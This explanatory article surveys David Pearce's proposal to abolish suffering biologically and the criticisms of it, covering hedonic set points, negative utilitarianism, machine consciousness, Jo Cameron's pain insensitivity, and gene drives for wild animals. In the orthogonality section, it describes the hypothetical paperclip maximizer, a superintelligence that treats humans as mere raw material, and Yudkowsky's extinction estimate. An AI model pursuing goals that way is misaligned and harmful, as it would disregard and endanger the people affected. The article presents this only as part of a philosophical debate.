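# Criticisms of David Pearce's abolitionism and views on superintelligence, with his replies

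## What Pearce proposes, and what he believes about minds and machines

David Pearce (born 1959) is a British philosopher who argues that humanity should use biotechnology to end suffering in people and every other animal that can feel. He made this case in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto he published online in 1995. Three years later, he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. Transhumanists hope to improve human beings through technology, usually to give them longer lives and sharper minds, whereas Pearce cares most about how life feels. He also believes that no digital machine can have a mind, however clever its behaviour, which puts him in a minority among transhumanists.

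Some psychologists think suffering has uses that Pearce underrates, and some people who share his concern for animals doubt that anyone can redesign wild nature, or that doing so should come first. Physicists object to his quantum theory of consciousness. AI risk researchers dispute his view that a superintelligence in the full sense would care what others feel.

### The abolitionist project

Pearce calls his proposal the abolitionist project. It starts from hedonic tone, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels. The neutral point on that scale is hedonic zero. People differ in their hedonic set point, the level of mood to which they tend to return after events such as a promotion or a bereavement. Feedback mechanisms in the brain, known as the "hedonic treadmill", cause this return. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), Pearce argued that genes could have encoded lifelong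 happiness as easily as restlessness, but that discontented, anxious and jealous ancestors left more descendants.

If that is right, better circumstances cannot raise mood for long, and a lasting improvement requires changing the set point, which Pearce calls hedonic recalibration. He also thinks politics matters. In *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering*, Pearce (2019) called closing factory farms and slaughterhouses the most urgent priority. But he thinks misery will keep coming back as long as the genes behind it persist.

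Pearce would start with reproduction. Prospective parents would choose embryos, and later edit them, with the child's likely temperament in mind. As more parents did so, selection would begin to favour genes for cheerfulness over genes for anxiety. Gene therapy to lift the mood of adults would come later. As evidence that such cheerful lives are possible, Pearce points to "hyperthymic" people, whose set points are unusually high. His favourite example is Jo Cameron, whose rare mutations leave her feeling almost no pain or anxiety. *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview by William Joy, discusses such people both as a model and as a source of warnings, since Pearce wants researchers to look for the less obvious pitfalls of being born happy.

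On HedWeb's *January* page (2026), which collects his posts, Pearce names a dozen genes that, if modified, might "trivialise" unpleasant experience. Some mutations in one of them, SCN9A, abolish physical pain. He concedes that the genetics is hard because many genes affect mood, each has several functions, and their effects depend on development and environment. He would extend the programme to other species, partly with gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population.

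Pearce proposes a motivational system built on "gradients of bliss", in which even the worst states feel good, but some still feel better than others and so still guide action. This is like adding 11 to every point on a mood scale that runs from −10 to +10, so that it runs from +1 to +21. A common misreading is that he wants everyone to feel maximum pleasure all the time.

| State | Today | Shifted scale | Uniform bliss |
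|---|---|---|---|
| Hand on a hot stove | −8 | +3 | +21 |
| Dull afternoon | 0 | +11 | +21 |
| Good news from a friend | +6 | +17 | +21 |

Taking the hand off the stove and returning to the dull afternoon is an improvement of 8 points on both today's scale and the shifted one. In general, if *u*(*x*) is the old value of a state and *v*(*x*) = *u*(*x*) + 11 is the new one, then *v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*) = *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) for every pair of states. Adding a constant also raises the average value of every gamble by the same amount, so choices under risk do not change either. In the last column every difference is zero, so someone whose experiences had those values would have no felt reason to move the hand.

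All this assumes that differences between hedonic states guide behaviour, and that their position relative to zero does not matter. Pearce says that an intelligent agent needs sensitivity to information, and can in principle have it whether its moods range over bliss or over misery. His example in the HedWeb posts is lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasant throughout. Uniform bliss would mean giving up hedonic signalling altogether, perhaps by having unfeeling machines do its work. He regards that as possible but more radical than his proposal.

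Pearce's numbers are more ambitious than those in the table. He imagines our descendants living between about +70, at their worst, and +100, compared with −10 to +10 today. That range is wider than ours as well as higher, so it would leave more room for contrast.

He also says that recalibration is neutral between preferences. Someone who likes Mozart better than Morrissey can still prefer him from a higher baseline, and nobody has to accept another person's utopia. But Pearce told Joy that this is the "homely story" he tells a conservative audience, and that in practice he expects the change to transform life beyond anything people can now imagine.

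Pearce wants to abolish only *involuntary* suffering, and he blames himself for not always including that word. People who want to stay sad may do so, though he expects that the option will one day sound as odd as "optional migraines". As of 2025 he thought suffering would last at least several more centuries, because every parent in the world would have to accept genetic editing and because factory farming was still spreading. In 2026 he wondered whether AI might shorten this to decades, then decided that political obstacles probably made the hope utopian.

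### Negative utilitarianism, and why he plays it down

Pearce's own ethics is narrower than the abolitionist project. He is a negative utilitarian, which means he considers reducing suffering the overriding moral aim. His version is "lexical": the outcome with less suffering is always better, and happiness matters only when two outcomes contain equal suffering. A world with 9 units of suffering and no joy is therefore better than one with 10 units of suffering and a million units of joy. Pearce accepts such verdicts. He would "walk away from Omelas", the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the torment of one child.

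Pearce argues that a negative utilitarian can consistently campaign for superhuman bliss, because disappointment is also a kind of suffering. If the prospect of a merely tolerable future leaves people even slightly wistful, that is a reason to offer them something better.

Still, Pearce would rather not discuss negative utilitarianism. He told Joy that it distracts from the abolitionist project and may even harm it, because the conversation soon turns to whether a benevolent person should destroy the world. If suffering is all that counts, ending life would end suffering faster than rewriting genomes would. Pearce says he has no such plan, and in 2026 he called advocating omnicide a dangerous distraction that turns potential supporters into enemies.

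Pearce argues that abolitionism needs much weaker premises than negative utilitarianism. He lists classical and preference utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics, duty-based ethics and Buddhism as compatible with recalibration. He requires only that a moral outlook not be committed to preserving involuntary suffering. He often points out that the World Health Organization already defines health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being", which goes further than he does, since the happy descendants he envisages would still have dips in well-being. Someone can therefore reject negative utilitarianism and remain an abolitionist, so an objection to one does not automatically count against the other.

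### Why he thinks computers have no minds

Whether machines can suffer matters a great deal to a project that aims to end all suffering. Pearce thinks they cannot. Put as numbered steps, his reasoning is this:

1. Experience is the intrinsic nature of the physical.
2. A mind needs phenomenal binding, the joining of many separate processes into one unified experience.
3. Classical computers, whose every bit is definitely a 0 or a 1, cannot bind.
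4. Without binding there is no subject of experience, and so nobody to feel pleasure or pain.
5. A full-spectrum superintelligence would have to be such a subject.

Pearce concludes that digital systems, including language models, have no pleasure-pain axis and cannot be full-spectrum superintelligences. He calls them digital zombies, meaning systems that behave intelligently but have no unified experience.

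Pearce's claim about the physical world sounds the strangest. He accepts that the equations of physics completely describe what matter does, but argues, following Bertrand Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington, that they leave open what matter *is*. He suggests that it is experience, in tiny and mostly disconnected pieces. This does not make everything a mind, since neither a hydrogen atom nor a person in dreamless sleep has a point of view.

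Binding combines separate pieces of experience into a single mind. A football fan sees twenty-two players moving at once, although different groups of nerve cells handle edges, colours and motion. Some patients lose part of this ability. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia cannot see movement. Pearce asks why we have this ability at all, when each of the brain's 86 billion neurons might have had at most its own speck of experience, with no unified mind to see the match.

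Pearce's case against sentient digital computers rests on a thought experiment discussed in *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience* (Vinding and Pearce, 2021), an interview by Magnus Vinding, who writes on the ethics of suffering. In it, every 1 and 0 in a computer is replaced with a "micro-pixel" of experience, so that each one feels like something, and the program runs as before. Pearce argues that nothing in the program makes the pixels merge, and that neither faster execution nor more complicated code would change that. The result is what he calls a micro-experiential zombie, a collection of separate specks of experience. If the pixels did merge, the bits would no longer be separate and the program would fail to run, which is why he says that digital computers work only *because* they are not sentient.

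The first numbered step matters less to this argument than its position suggests. On the ordinary view that bits feel nothing, Pearce concludes directly that computers are zombies. The micro-pixels are the most experience that a believer in machine minds could be granted, and he argues that they still don't form a unified subject. The argument depends on his rejection of "strong emergence", the idea that a unified mind might arise from parts whose physics gives no hint of it. He thinks that would be akin to magic, but allows that if it does happen, digital minds are possible after all.

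But neurons are separate cells, so the same reasoning seems to rule out unified minds in brains too. Pearce replies that brains bind by quantum means, a conjecture he wants physicists to test. Vinding notes that a person can doubt digital sentience without accepting the quantum conjecture. They can hold that a unified mind needs some unified physical state and leave open which kind.

Pearce treats the view that experience is the essence of the physical as a working assumption, and the quantum account as only a hypothesis. Yet in the HedWeb posts he calls his credence in digital minds "exceedingly low". He does think networks grown from living neurons could suffer, and he worries about laboratory "mini-brains". He thinks quantum computers might have some kind of experience, but sees no reason to expect it to include pleasure or pain. Pearce told Joy that if he is wrong about ordinary computers,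 the abolitionist project "would be transformed", presumably because it would then have to cover machines.

### Full-spectrum superintelligence

These views allow for highly capable AI. Pearce says that the recent progress of language models blindsided him, and he is wary of setting upper limits on zombie intelligence. He observes that binding helps people play chess, but that the chess program Stockfish beats every human player without it.

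His doubt concerns a richer notion, "full-spectrum superintelligence", his term for a superhuman mind that grasps both the physical facts and what experiences feel like from the inside. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) sums it up as "Turing plus Shulgin", after Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, and Alexander Shulgin, the chemist known for his psychedelic drugs. Pearce's 2012 essay gives six provisional requirements. Such a mind must bind its experience into a model of the world, and must have a self or something that does the same job. It must be able to take the perspective of others, tell what matters from what is trivial, and reason across many kinds of consciousness, including kinds no human has had. The sixth requirement is the mathematical and verbal problem-solving that IQ tests score. Pearce thinks growing computer power clearly speeds up only this last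 ability.

The definition requires binding, so a machine that cannot bind does not qualify, however well it performs. We therefore cannot predict from the definition alone what such a machine could do.

Pearce expects genuine superintelligence to descend from humans. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* he imagines people who edit their own genes with the help of AI, become more intelligent, and use that intelligence to make better edits. He gives an example of how this might work. Extra copies of the gene for a brain receptor called NR2B made laboratory mice better learners, but also seem to have made them more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the change might add a variant of SCN9A that raises the pain threshold, and use software to work out how the two edits interact. He thinks AI will be useful for editing many genes because the number of combinations grows so quickly. He also expects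 people to carry AI on chips in their brains. He told Rémi Sussan in *Transhumanism 2025* (2025) that humans will then be able to do everything digital zombies can, "and much more".

### The orthogonality thesis and the paperclip maximizer

Most writers on AI risk use a narrower idea of intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses the word to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Using this definition, he states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", where a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. There are minor exceptions, such as a very simple system that might not have the memory to hold a very complicated goal. The thesis covers only which combinations are possible and doesn't predict which goals engineers will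 build in.

The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It need not hate anyone to treat humans, like everything else, only as help, obstacles or raw material. Bostrom also describes an AI that only counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and suggests that goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

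Pearce agrees with part of this. He says a zombie could fill the universe with bliss or agony, depending on its programming, without understanding either. But he rejects orthogonality for full-spectrum superintelligences. He holds that agony is objectively bad, that anyone who feels it knows this directly, and that a full-spectrum superintelligence would know it about everyone's agony and act accordingly.

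Pearce also does not expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that it probably will, puts the chance above 99 per cent, by Pearce's account. Pearce told Joy that there would be no "zombie putsch or paperclip explosion". He introduced this disagreement with the word "sadly", because extinction would have ended suffering, which he expects to continue for hundreds of years.

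## Whether people need suffering, and whether happiness is enough

In *If It Were Possible to Abolish Suffering, Should We Do It?* (Pearce and Bastian, 2020), a written debate on the website Pairagraph, the psychologist Brock Bastian answered the title's question with "of course". But he doubts that people can abolish suffering, and doubts that abolishing it would bring them much happiness.

### Adaptation, contrast and the pursuit of happiness

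Bastian (2018), in *The Other Side of Happiness*, gave four reasons to be sceptical of Pearce's project. The first was that habituation wears down pleasure just as it wears down pain, so a lifetime in a luxury resort would soon stop being much of a pleasure. This is a good argument against seeking happiness through luxury, but a weak one against Pearce, who says the same about the hedonic treadmill and concludes that the set point itself has to move. Bastian replied in the debate that engineers would then have to alter the mechanism of adaptation too, or it would bring people back to their normal range. Some people have naturally high set points, which suggests that a high baseline can last, at least in someone born with it. This doesn't establish that gene therapy could permanently raise an adult's mood.

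Bastian also thinks pleasure depends on contrast, as when a hot spa feels best straight after a freezing pool. He cites a study in which Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman showed volunteers twelve film clips, some pleasant (ocean waves) and some unpleasant (corpses), lasting either 30 or 90 seconds. The volunteers rated their feelings moment by moment, then rated each clip as a whole. Their ratings of the most intense moment and the last one best predicted the overall rating, and the length of the clip mattered little. Bastian infers that low points make the highs higher and help to make a life memorable and meaningful.

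The clips do not support so strong a conclusion. If people remember peaks and endings, they would also remember them in a life that ranged from +70 to +100, and Pearce told Bastian that future people could make hedonic contrast "as deep or shallow as desired". Bastian's more radical claim is that people who never felt bad would not know what feeling good was. Pearce answered that a better mood does not lose its value when other people's moods improve too, whereas a 25 per cent pay rise may leave someone unhappy if their colleagues get 50 per cent. He added that lifelong depressives suffer horribly, although they have no happiness of their own to compare their suffering with. This is a good reply, because it is hard to see why joy would need a contrast if misery does not.

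Bastian replied by citing Henry Beecher, who noticed during the Second World War that many badly wounded soldiers reported no pain. Their wounds meant that they could go home. Bastian concluded that pain is relative. But Beecher's observation is about whether a wound hurts, and a pain that someone does feel may still be bad without being compared to anything. Bastian has a stronger argument when he suggests that, in a world without pain, "low-levels of bliss might feel quite uncomfortable". If they did, they would fall below hedonic zero even if the engineers had rated them above it, and the project would have failed. Pearce assumes that a dip in happiness can be sharp enough to guide someone's behaviour without hurting.

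The paradox of hedonism, which Bastian takes from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, is that people who aim directly at happiness tend to miss it. Someone disappointed by their savings for a house saves harder, but someone who checks whether they are happy and is disappointed becomes less happy as a result. Bastian cites a 2003 paper by Jonathan Schooler and colleagues for this effect. But a child born with a high set point isn't trying to be happy, so the paradox is a weaker objection to embryo selection than to self-help books.

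In the debate, Bastian also worried that people alive today will get worse at learning from loss and failure if society treats the end of suffering as the goal. Pearce agreed that nobody should comfort a trauma victim by talking about blissful descendants, but he compared Bastian's worry to the nineteenth-century resistance to anaesthesia in childbirth. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* quotes one opponent, the obstetrics professor Charles Meigs, who considered labour pains "a most desirable, salutary and conservative manifestation of the life force". Bastian, who would also want anaesthetic for surgery, replied that relieving particular pains is different from removing the ability to feel any. He is right that the comparison is limited, because someone who can never feel pain has no medical team watching for danger, as an anaesthetised patient does.

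### The paracetamol experiment

Bastian's remaining argument is that pain and pleasure share physiology, so numbing one may numb the other. He relies on *Over-the-Counter Relief From Pains and Pleasures Alike*, a paper by researchers at Ohio State University. Across two studies, 167 students took either 1,000 mg of paracetamol or a placebo. An hour later they looked at forty pictures, ranging from extremely unpleasant to extremely pleasant, and rated each from −5 to +5. They then viewed the pictures again and rated how strongly they felt, from 0 to 10.

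Students who had taken paracetamol gave milder ratings at both ends of the scale, and the difference was larger for the more extreme pictures. In one of the two studies, the students also judged how blue each picture was. Paracetamol did not affect those answers, so it had not simply made students avoid the ends of any rating scale.

Follow-up work is mixed. In *A Social Analgesic?*, volunteers who had taken paracetamol felt less pleasure when reading about other people's good experiences, though they did not rate those experiences as significantly less pleasant for the people having them. That fits the original result. But in *Electrocortical Effects of Acetaminophen during Emotional Picture Viewing*, Garrison, McDonald and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity and found, contrary to their prediction, that a standard dose did not reliably change the response to emotional pictures.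 *Social pain*, a systematic review, consistently found across trials that paracetamol dulls the hurt of rejection, but this concerns only unpleasant feelings. None of these studies directly repeated the picture ratings, so they neither confirm nor overturn Bastian's main evidence.

If the finding is right, paracetamol does something like multiplying every feeling by 0.8, so that −8 becomes −6.4 and +6 becomes +4.8. Pearce instead wants to add a constant to every feeling. A drug that compresses the scale is poor evidence that nothing could shift it, but it does give genetic engineers a reason to check what else an edit dulls when it reduces pain. Pearce and Bastian did not discuss the experiment in their debate.

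### Jo Cameron

Bastian made his best objection only in the debate. He pointed out that pain, panic and fear are alarms. Less pleasure might make someone less keen to approach a reward, he argued, but sudden pain makes them avoid a threat. He said that keeping the survival value of these states while abolishing the states "falls somewhere between unlikely and impossible". A fall from +11 to +3 on the shifted scale is the same size as a fall from 0 to −8, but Bastian doubts that a brain would react to both with the same urgency.

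Pearce did not answer that point directly. He said that a small minority of "high-functioning people" already live mostly or entirely on gradients of well-being, and that the risks were reasons for more research. The case of Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman he often cites, shows how one such life has gone.

Cameron came to researchers' attention at 66, after surgeons removed a bone at the base of her thumb. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues reported in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (2019) that she scored her pain at 0 out of 10 and needed nothing stronger than paracetamol. They traced this to low activity of FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance made by the body. Cameron has a common variant of the FAAH gene that weakens the enzyme. She also lacks about 8,000 letters of DNA nearby, in a stretch the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood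 contained 70 per cent more anandamide than the average for four other people. Her son has the deletion without the variant, and is partly insensitive to pain. James Cox, who worked on the study, told the International Association for the Study of Pain that she was the first person he knew of with both mutations.

*Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) explained more of the mechanism. The researchers cut the same stretch of DNA from one copy of the chromosome in human kidney cells, and the output of the FAAH gene fell by about half. The missing stretch contains an element that boosts the gene, and disrupting it also led the cells to add chemical tags that silence FAAH. The researchers then compared Cameron's skin cells with those of four other women. More than 1,100 genes differed at least twofold in activity, including BDNF,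 a gene linked to mood, which was ten times as active in Cameron's cells. They had not tested whether BDNF is also more active in her other tissues, and the skin-cell result alone does not explain her cheerful temperament.

Lowering FAAH by other means doesn't reliably reproduce Jo Cameron's traits either. By 2023, companies had spent twenty years developing drugs that block the enzyme, and none had reached clinical use. One failed to relieve arthritis pain in the knee, and another caused a fatal brain reaction, which researchers later attributed to its effects on molecules other than FAAH. Andrei Okorokov, one of the researchers who studied Cameron, pointed out in Science Friday's *What Can We Learn From A Woman Who Feels No Pain?* (2023) that the drugs were meant to block the enzyme completely, whereas her mutations only reduce its activity. A later mouse study, *Characterization of cell-type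 specific knockout of different elements of the endocannabinoid system*, removed FAAH from one type of brain cell. After stress, those mice seemed if anything more anxious than normal ones, though the genetic effect was marginal (p = 0.067).

Cameron does well in daily life. At 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires for both anxiety and depression. Habib and colleagues describe her as active, talkative and optimistic. She is married and has two children, whose births did not hurt. She also responds to problems as Pearce would hope. According to Ariel Levy's *New Yorker* profile, quoted in NextDraft's *Pain and Buffering*, she immediately looks for a way to fix whatever goes wrong and does not dwell on being unhappy.

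Her condition has harmed her body, though. She has scars on her arms and hands, and has often smelled her own flesh burning before noticing an injury. In the BBC's *The woman who doesn't feel pain*, she said, "I didn't know my hip was gone until it was really gone", by which time she could not walk. She is also forgetful and often loses words mid-sentence. She said that pain is there for a reason and that it would be nice to have the warning, but she would not change how she is.

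Cameron is good evidence for half of what Pearce needs to show. She shows that an adult can plan, solve problems and care for a family with almost no anxiety, which counts against the idea that everyone needs regular distress to function. But she has no substitute for pain. On Pearce's shifted scale, touching a hot stove would still feel clearly worse than not touching it, whereas Cameron may not notice a burn until she smells it. Her injuries therefore show the danger of losing the signal, but they aren't evidence about whether a milder one would have prevented them.

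Cameron's life is limited evidence in other ways too. Doctors noticed her only in old age, and they would never have noticed someone with a similar condition who died of an undetected injury as a child. The Conversation's *The painless woman helps us see how anxiety and fear fit* points out that people born with no sense of pain at all often injure themselves, and Okorokov thinks pain matters most in childhood. *The Woman without Pain* (2020), a blog post on the profile, singles out Levy's question of how much of Cameron's character comes from her mutations. Cameron has also lived among people who do feel fear, some of whom presumably worried on her behalf. A whole society of people like her might be worse at noticing danger, or might compensate with better protective equipment.

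Her case doesn't settle Bastian's argument about shared physiology either, because the questionnaires measured symptoms of anxiety and depression, not the intensity of her pleasures. She seems happy, which is some evidence against the claim that removing pain makes life flat, but her highs might still be lower than other people's.

### Felt and unfelt substitutes

Pearce describes two replacements for pain. One is the felt gradients of his shifted scale. The other is a device, such as a "smart neurochip", that detects damage and responds to it without anyone feeling anything.

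Bastian's objection applies mainly to felt gradients, because a slightly less blissful moment might not get a person's attention in time. A chip could pull the person's hand away from a hot stove before they noticed it. Chips seem less suited to slow problems like Cameron's hip, where the person has to decide to rest, see a doctor or accept an operation. A chip could send a warning, but people ignore warnings, and pain is useful partly because it is hard to ignore. A warning that was impossible to ignore would have to either feel bad or take some control away from the person.

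Pearce defends both substitutes for pain in his reply to objection 25 in HedWeb's *Objections*, a numbered list of criticisms with his answers. He argues that the important thing about pain is its function. Engineers already build robots that avoid damage without feeling anything. If another mechanism can do what pain does, he argues, the main secular case against abolition fails, because only a "misanthropic nihilist" would want agony for its own sake.

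He then concedes that functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its role and that different materials could fill that role, may be wrong. Unpleasantness might be indispensable for "certain critical acts of judgement or discernment", or for honest self-examination. If people valued those abilities more than the end of suffering, he says, abolitionism would have more limited appeal. He also warns against extrapolating from today's primitive robots.

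Pearce's theory of mind makes this concession harder to set aside. He told Joy that consciousness must have causal power, since otherwise people could not talk about it. If the way an experience feels affects what the brain does, then changing the feeling might also change the behaviour. A functionalist need not worry much about swapping one signal for another, but Pearce needs evidence that each swap works. People like Cameron provide some evidence for anxiety, but there is much less for remorse or for the nagging sense that an argument one has just made is wrong.

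### Values other than happiness

Even if the engineering worked, some people would object that Pearce cares about too few things. Value pluralists hold that things such as knowledge, love, achievement and freedom matter for their own sake, not just as ways of feeling good. In *The pleasure of suffering*, an interview about his book *The Sweet Spot*, Bloom criticises fellow psychologists who think that only pleasure matters. He argues that a meaningful life includes goals that involve some suffering.

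Bloom and Pearce disagree less than this suggests. As *Can we live a good life without suffering?* notes, Bloom distinguishes chosen from unchosen suffering, and Pearce wants to abolish only the unchosen kind. But Pearce also told Joy that unpleasant states could become physiologically impossible and "ultimately inconceivable". People born into that world could not choose to suffer either, even by running a marathon.

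Pearce replies to pluralists that recalibration can leave their other values intact. In a 2013 online discussion with Yudkowsky, he said that these included the belief that there are more important things in life than happiness. This seems a fair answer for much of what pluralists care about. A happier scientist can still prefer a true theory to a comforting one, if the gradients of well-being work.

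Grief is a harder case for Pearce. Suppose a father's mood falls from +95 to +75 when his daughter dies. He cries, arranges the funeral and thinks of her for years, but he always feels better than anyone alive today has ever felt. A pluralist can say that something has gone wrong here, because her death deserves a response that hurts. They can think pain is sometimes fitting without thinking it is good in general. In his reply to objection 25, Pearce says that non-utilitarians mostly value suffering for what it does, and he answers them on that basis. But a substitute that served the same function would not satisfy someone who thinks the hurt itself is part of loving a person who has died. Pearce can still ask whether keeping that hurt is worth all the other suffering in the world, and most pluralists would probably say no. That argument concedes, however, that abolishing suffering would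 mean losing something valuable.

Yudkowsky objected in the same discussion that he did not want to be extremely happy all the time. He said he had grown up reading Pearce and had accepted extreme happiness as "a dutiful obligation" until he concluded that the universe has no built-in standard requiring it. He was glad for future beings to be "pretty happy most of the time". He granted that becoming extremely happy might leave most of him intact, but asked why he should do it if he did not want to.

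The point about intact values does not answer him, since he had already granted most of it. Another participant suggested that anyone who experienced such happiness would see why it mattered. That may be true, but the experience would then have changed that person's values, which recalibration is supposed to leave alone. Pearce's method may change them anyway, since Pearce argues elsewhere in HedWeb's *Objections* that boosting the brain's dopamine system would strengthen motivation and make a wider range of activities rewarding. Those effects could be very good, but raising every mood by the same amount would not produce them.

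Pearce can easily reply that Yudkowsky himself need not take part, since nobody has to. Pearce also has little reason to insist, because in his ethics extra happiness is only a tiebreaker once suffering is gone. Their real disagreement is about the bad moments that "most of the time" still allows, and about children, who cannot choose their own set points under either man's plan.

Pearce does not always sound so accommodating. He told Joy that "archaic humans should be reprogrammed or retired". He also imagined the world's last suffering on a reservation for "ideological holdouts", whom he described as victims of a personality disorder or an ideology. He called that scenario fanciful, but this is an odd way to describe people making a choice he says should remain open to them.

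### Destroying the world to end suffering

Negative utilitarianism implies that a painless end to all life is better than any future that contains even one more headache. The philosopher R. N. Smart made this objection in 1958, and critics have raised it ever since.

Pearce concedes much of this. He told Joy in 2025 that he thought non-existence would have been better than life with all its suffering, but he denies that anything useful follows. He said that the world "has no OFF switch" and that triggering a collapse of the vacuum, a change in the basic state of space that would destroy everything, is science fiction, so "we must act accordingly." In an earlier online discussion, he said he wanted the law to uphold the sanctity of life precisely because he was a strict negative utilitarian.

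A negative utilitarian has good practical reasons to oppose attempting omnicide in the world as it is. An attempt would cause enormous suffering and would probably fail. If it killed every human but left other animals alive, it would remove the only species that might one day help them. But the objection is about what negative utilitarianism would imply if someone did find the switch, and Pearce's answer does not change that implication.

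He also points out that a superintelligence following classical utilitarianism might maximise pleasure by converting everything, even an already blissful civilisation, into whatever material produces the most pleasure per gram. Negative utilitarianism would leave that civilisation alone. This is a fair point against classical utilitarians, but pluralists can reject both outcomes because they think people's lives and projects matter beyond the pleasure or pain in them.

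Pearce's case for abolitionism is stronger when he keeps it separate from his own ethics, because a pluralist who thinks blowing up the planet would be monstrous can still support most of his programme. But the pluralist would have to weigh ending suffering against other goods, and might stop well short of making suffering impossible.

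## Whether wild nature can be redesigned, and whether that should come first

Most of the creatures that can suffer are wild animals, so making people happier would achieve only a small part of what Pearce wants. His critics dispute whether anyone could redesign wild nature, whether enough people would ever agree to it, and whether those who want less suffering should work on it now. These disputes are separate, though often conflated, because a project can be possible and still be a poor use of effort.

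### Contraception in place of famine and predation

Pearce accepts that well-meant help for wild animals could make things worse. He told George Dvorsky in *Engineering Compassionate Ecosystems* (2014) that feeding starving herbivores through the winter would cause a population explosion and then an ecological collapse. He would therefore limit births, mainly through immunocontraception, which uses a vaccine to make an animal's immune system prevent pregnancy. With fewer births, fewer animals would starve or be eaten.

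Pearce publishes much of this work through BLTC, an organisation he founded. In *Reprogramming Predators* (2009), he considered letting lions and other carnivores die out through contraception while park managers controlled the numbers of their former prey. Alternatively, lions could be kept but fed cultured meat, and gene edits or brain implants that reward peaceful behaviour would stop them hunting. He cites Kamunyak, a Kenyan lioness who adopted at least six baby oryxes between 2002 and 2004, as a hint that this might work. One unusual lioness is weak evidence about a species, and Pearce calls the whole plan "more of a sketch than a blueprint". He told Dvorsky that he wasn't convinced predators needed to survive even in a harmless form.

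Pearce's most detailed example is a health service for African elephants. In BLTC's *A Welfare State For Elephants?*, he put the cost at two to three billion dollars a year for about 500,000 animals, or roughly $5,000 each. Vaccinations, GPS chips, genome sequencing and contraception would cost at most a few hundred dollars per elephant. The expensive parts would be emergencies and old age. An elephant's last set of molars usually wears out in its late fifties, after which it slowly starves, so Pearce proposes false teeth. In droughts, elephants mostly die of hunger, because they are reluctant to leave the water to look for food. Staying near water makes them easy to find and feed, but an adult eats more than 200 kg a day. Feeding a tenth of the population for a hundred days would take about a million tonnes of vegetation.

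The scheme depends on contraception, because elephant numbers grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year in good conditions. At 4.5 per cent, both the population and the cost of the scheme would double in sixteen years. Pearce admits that his figures are rough estimates, and he gives no itemised budget. Still, little of the plan needs new science, and it is fairly good evidence that people could look after one wild species.

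But elephants are about the easiest case, because they are large, few and herbivorous, and healthy adults have almost no predators except humans. In *Will gene drives reduce wild animal suffering*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik estimates that there are about 10<sup>18</sup> insects and similar creatures. Even at a thousandth of a cent each, caring for them would cost $10 trillion a year.

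### How a gene drive works

Pearce thinks gene drives could overcome this problem because they spread by themselves. Animals have two copies of most genes and pass on one at random, so a new gene on one chromosome normally reaches about half of the young. A CRISPR gene drive carries the instructions for a tool that cuts DNA. In the cells that give rise to eggs or sperm, the tool cuts the partner chromosome at the matching spot. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive across, so both chromosomes have it. HedWeb's *Gene Drives & the Engineering of a Kinder Biosphere* (2026) gives an inheritance rate of about 95 to 99 per cent.

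Suppose one carrier joins a large population in which each animal has two young that survive to breed, and carriers are still rare enough to mate only with non-carriers. An ordinary gene passes to one of the two young on average, so after ten generations there is still about one carrier. A drive with 97 per cent inheritance passes to an average of 1.94 of them, so after ten generations there are about 755 carriers (1.94<sup>10</sup>). A drive can also spread a gene that harms its carriers. In this example, the drive would still spread if carriers left 48 per cent fewer young, because 1.94 × 0.52 is just over 1.

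In 2016, Pearce proposed in BLTC's *Compassionate Biology* using gene drives to spread versions of the pain gene SCN9A that dull pain without abolishing it. He estimated that a modestly talented amateur could build such a drive for under $10,000. It would change a fast-breeding insect species in two or three years and a small, fast-breeding vertebrate in two or three decades, but elephants would take two or three centuries. He thought a happy biosphere would cost several hundred million dollars, plus upkeep. At $10,000 each, drives for the 50,000 or so vertebrate species would cost $500 million, so his total seems to leave out most insects, of which biologists have named about a million species.

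It also seems to leave out what it would take to find an edit that works. Tomasik points out that people who lack the channel made by SCN9A can be otherwise healthy, whereas mice without it normally die soon after birth because they fail to feed. One team hand-fed such mice and got 130 adults from about 2,450 newborns, though better methods later raised survival to about 20 per cent. Pearce wants to turn the channel down, not remove it, so his edit might not be fatal, but these deaths show that researchers can't assume a change that is safe in one species will be safe in another.

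Nobody is close to using a gene drive in this way. Target Malaria, a research consortium, has built one that makes female malaria mosquitoes infertile, and caged populations collapsed within 7 to 11 generations. According to a 2026 survey on Pearce's website, HedWeb, field releases were still waiting for national approval in 2025, and no drive had permission for open release in the United States. Burkina Faso, one of the consortium's main partners, ordered it to stop work there in August 2025. The survey also calls pain-gene drives a long-range research target and says that changing predators responsibly would take "geological timescales", a far more cautious view than Pearce's.

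### Editing one part of a food web

A gene drive can spread a gene through a species even when the gene reduces its carriers' fitness, but it doesn't protect the species from competitors. Tomasik argues that if feeling less pain makes one species worse at surviving, unedited competitors will replace it and the pain will return. Edits would have to reach all the competitors at about the same time, and probably their predators and prey as well. Yet Pearce himself estimates that the insects on a savannah would be changed about two centuries before the elephants. Tomasik adds that even simultaneous edits would transform ecosystems, and that nobody knows whether this would lead to more wild animals or fewer.

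Pearce himself discusses several of these dangers. Versions of SCN9A that lower pain also weaken the sense of smell, which many animals need to find food and avoid danger. Natural selection would eventually disable a gene drive that harmed its carriers, so people would have to keep releasing new ones. He suggests starting with contained trials of edited animals that lack the drive, so that the gene cannot spread by itself. Such trials could show whether low-pain mice can look after themselves, but not how those mice would affect a whole forest.

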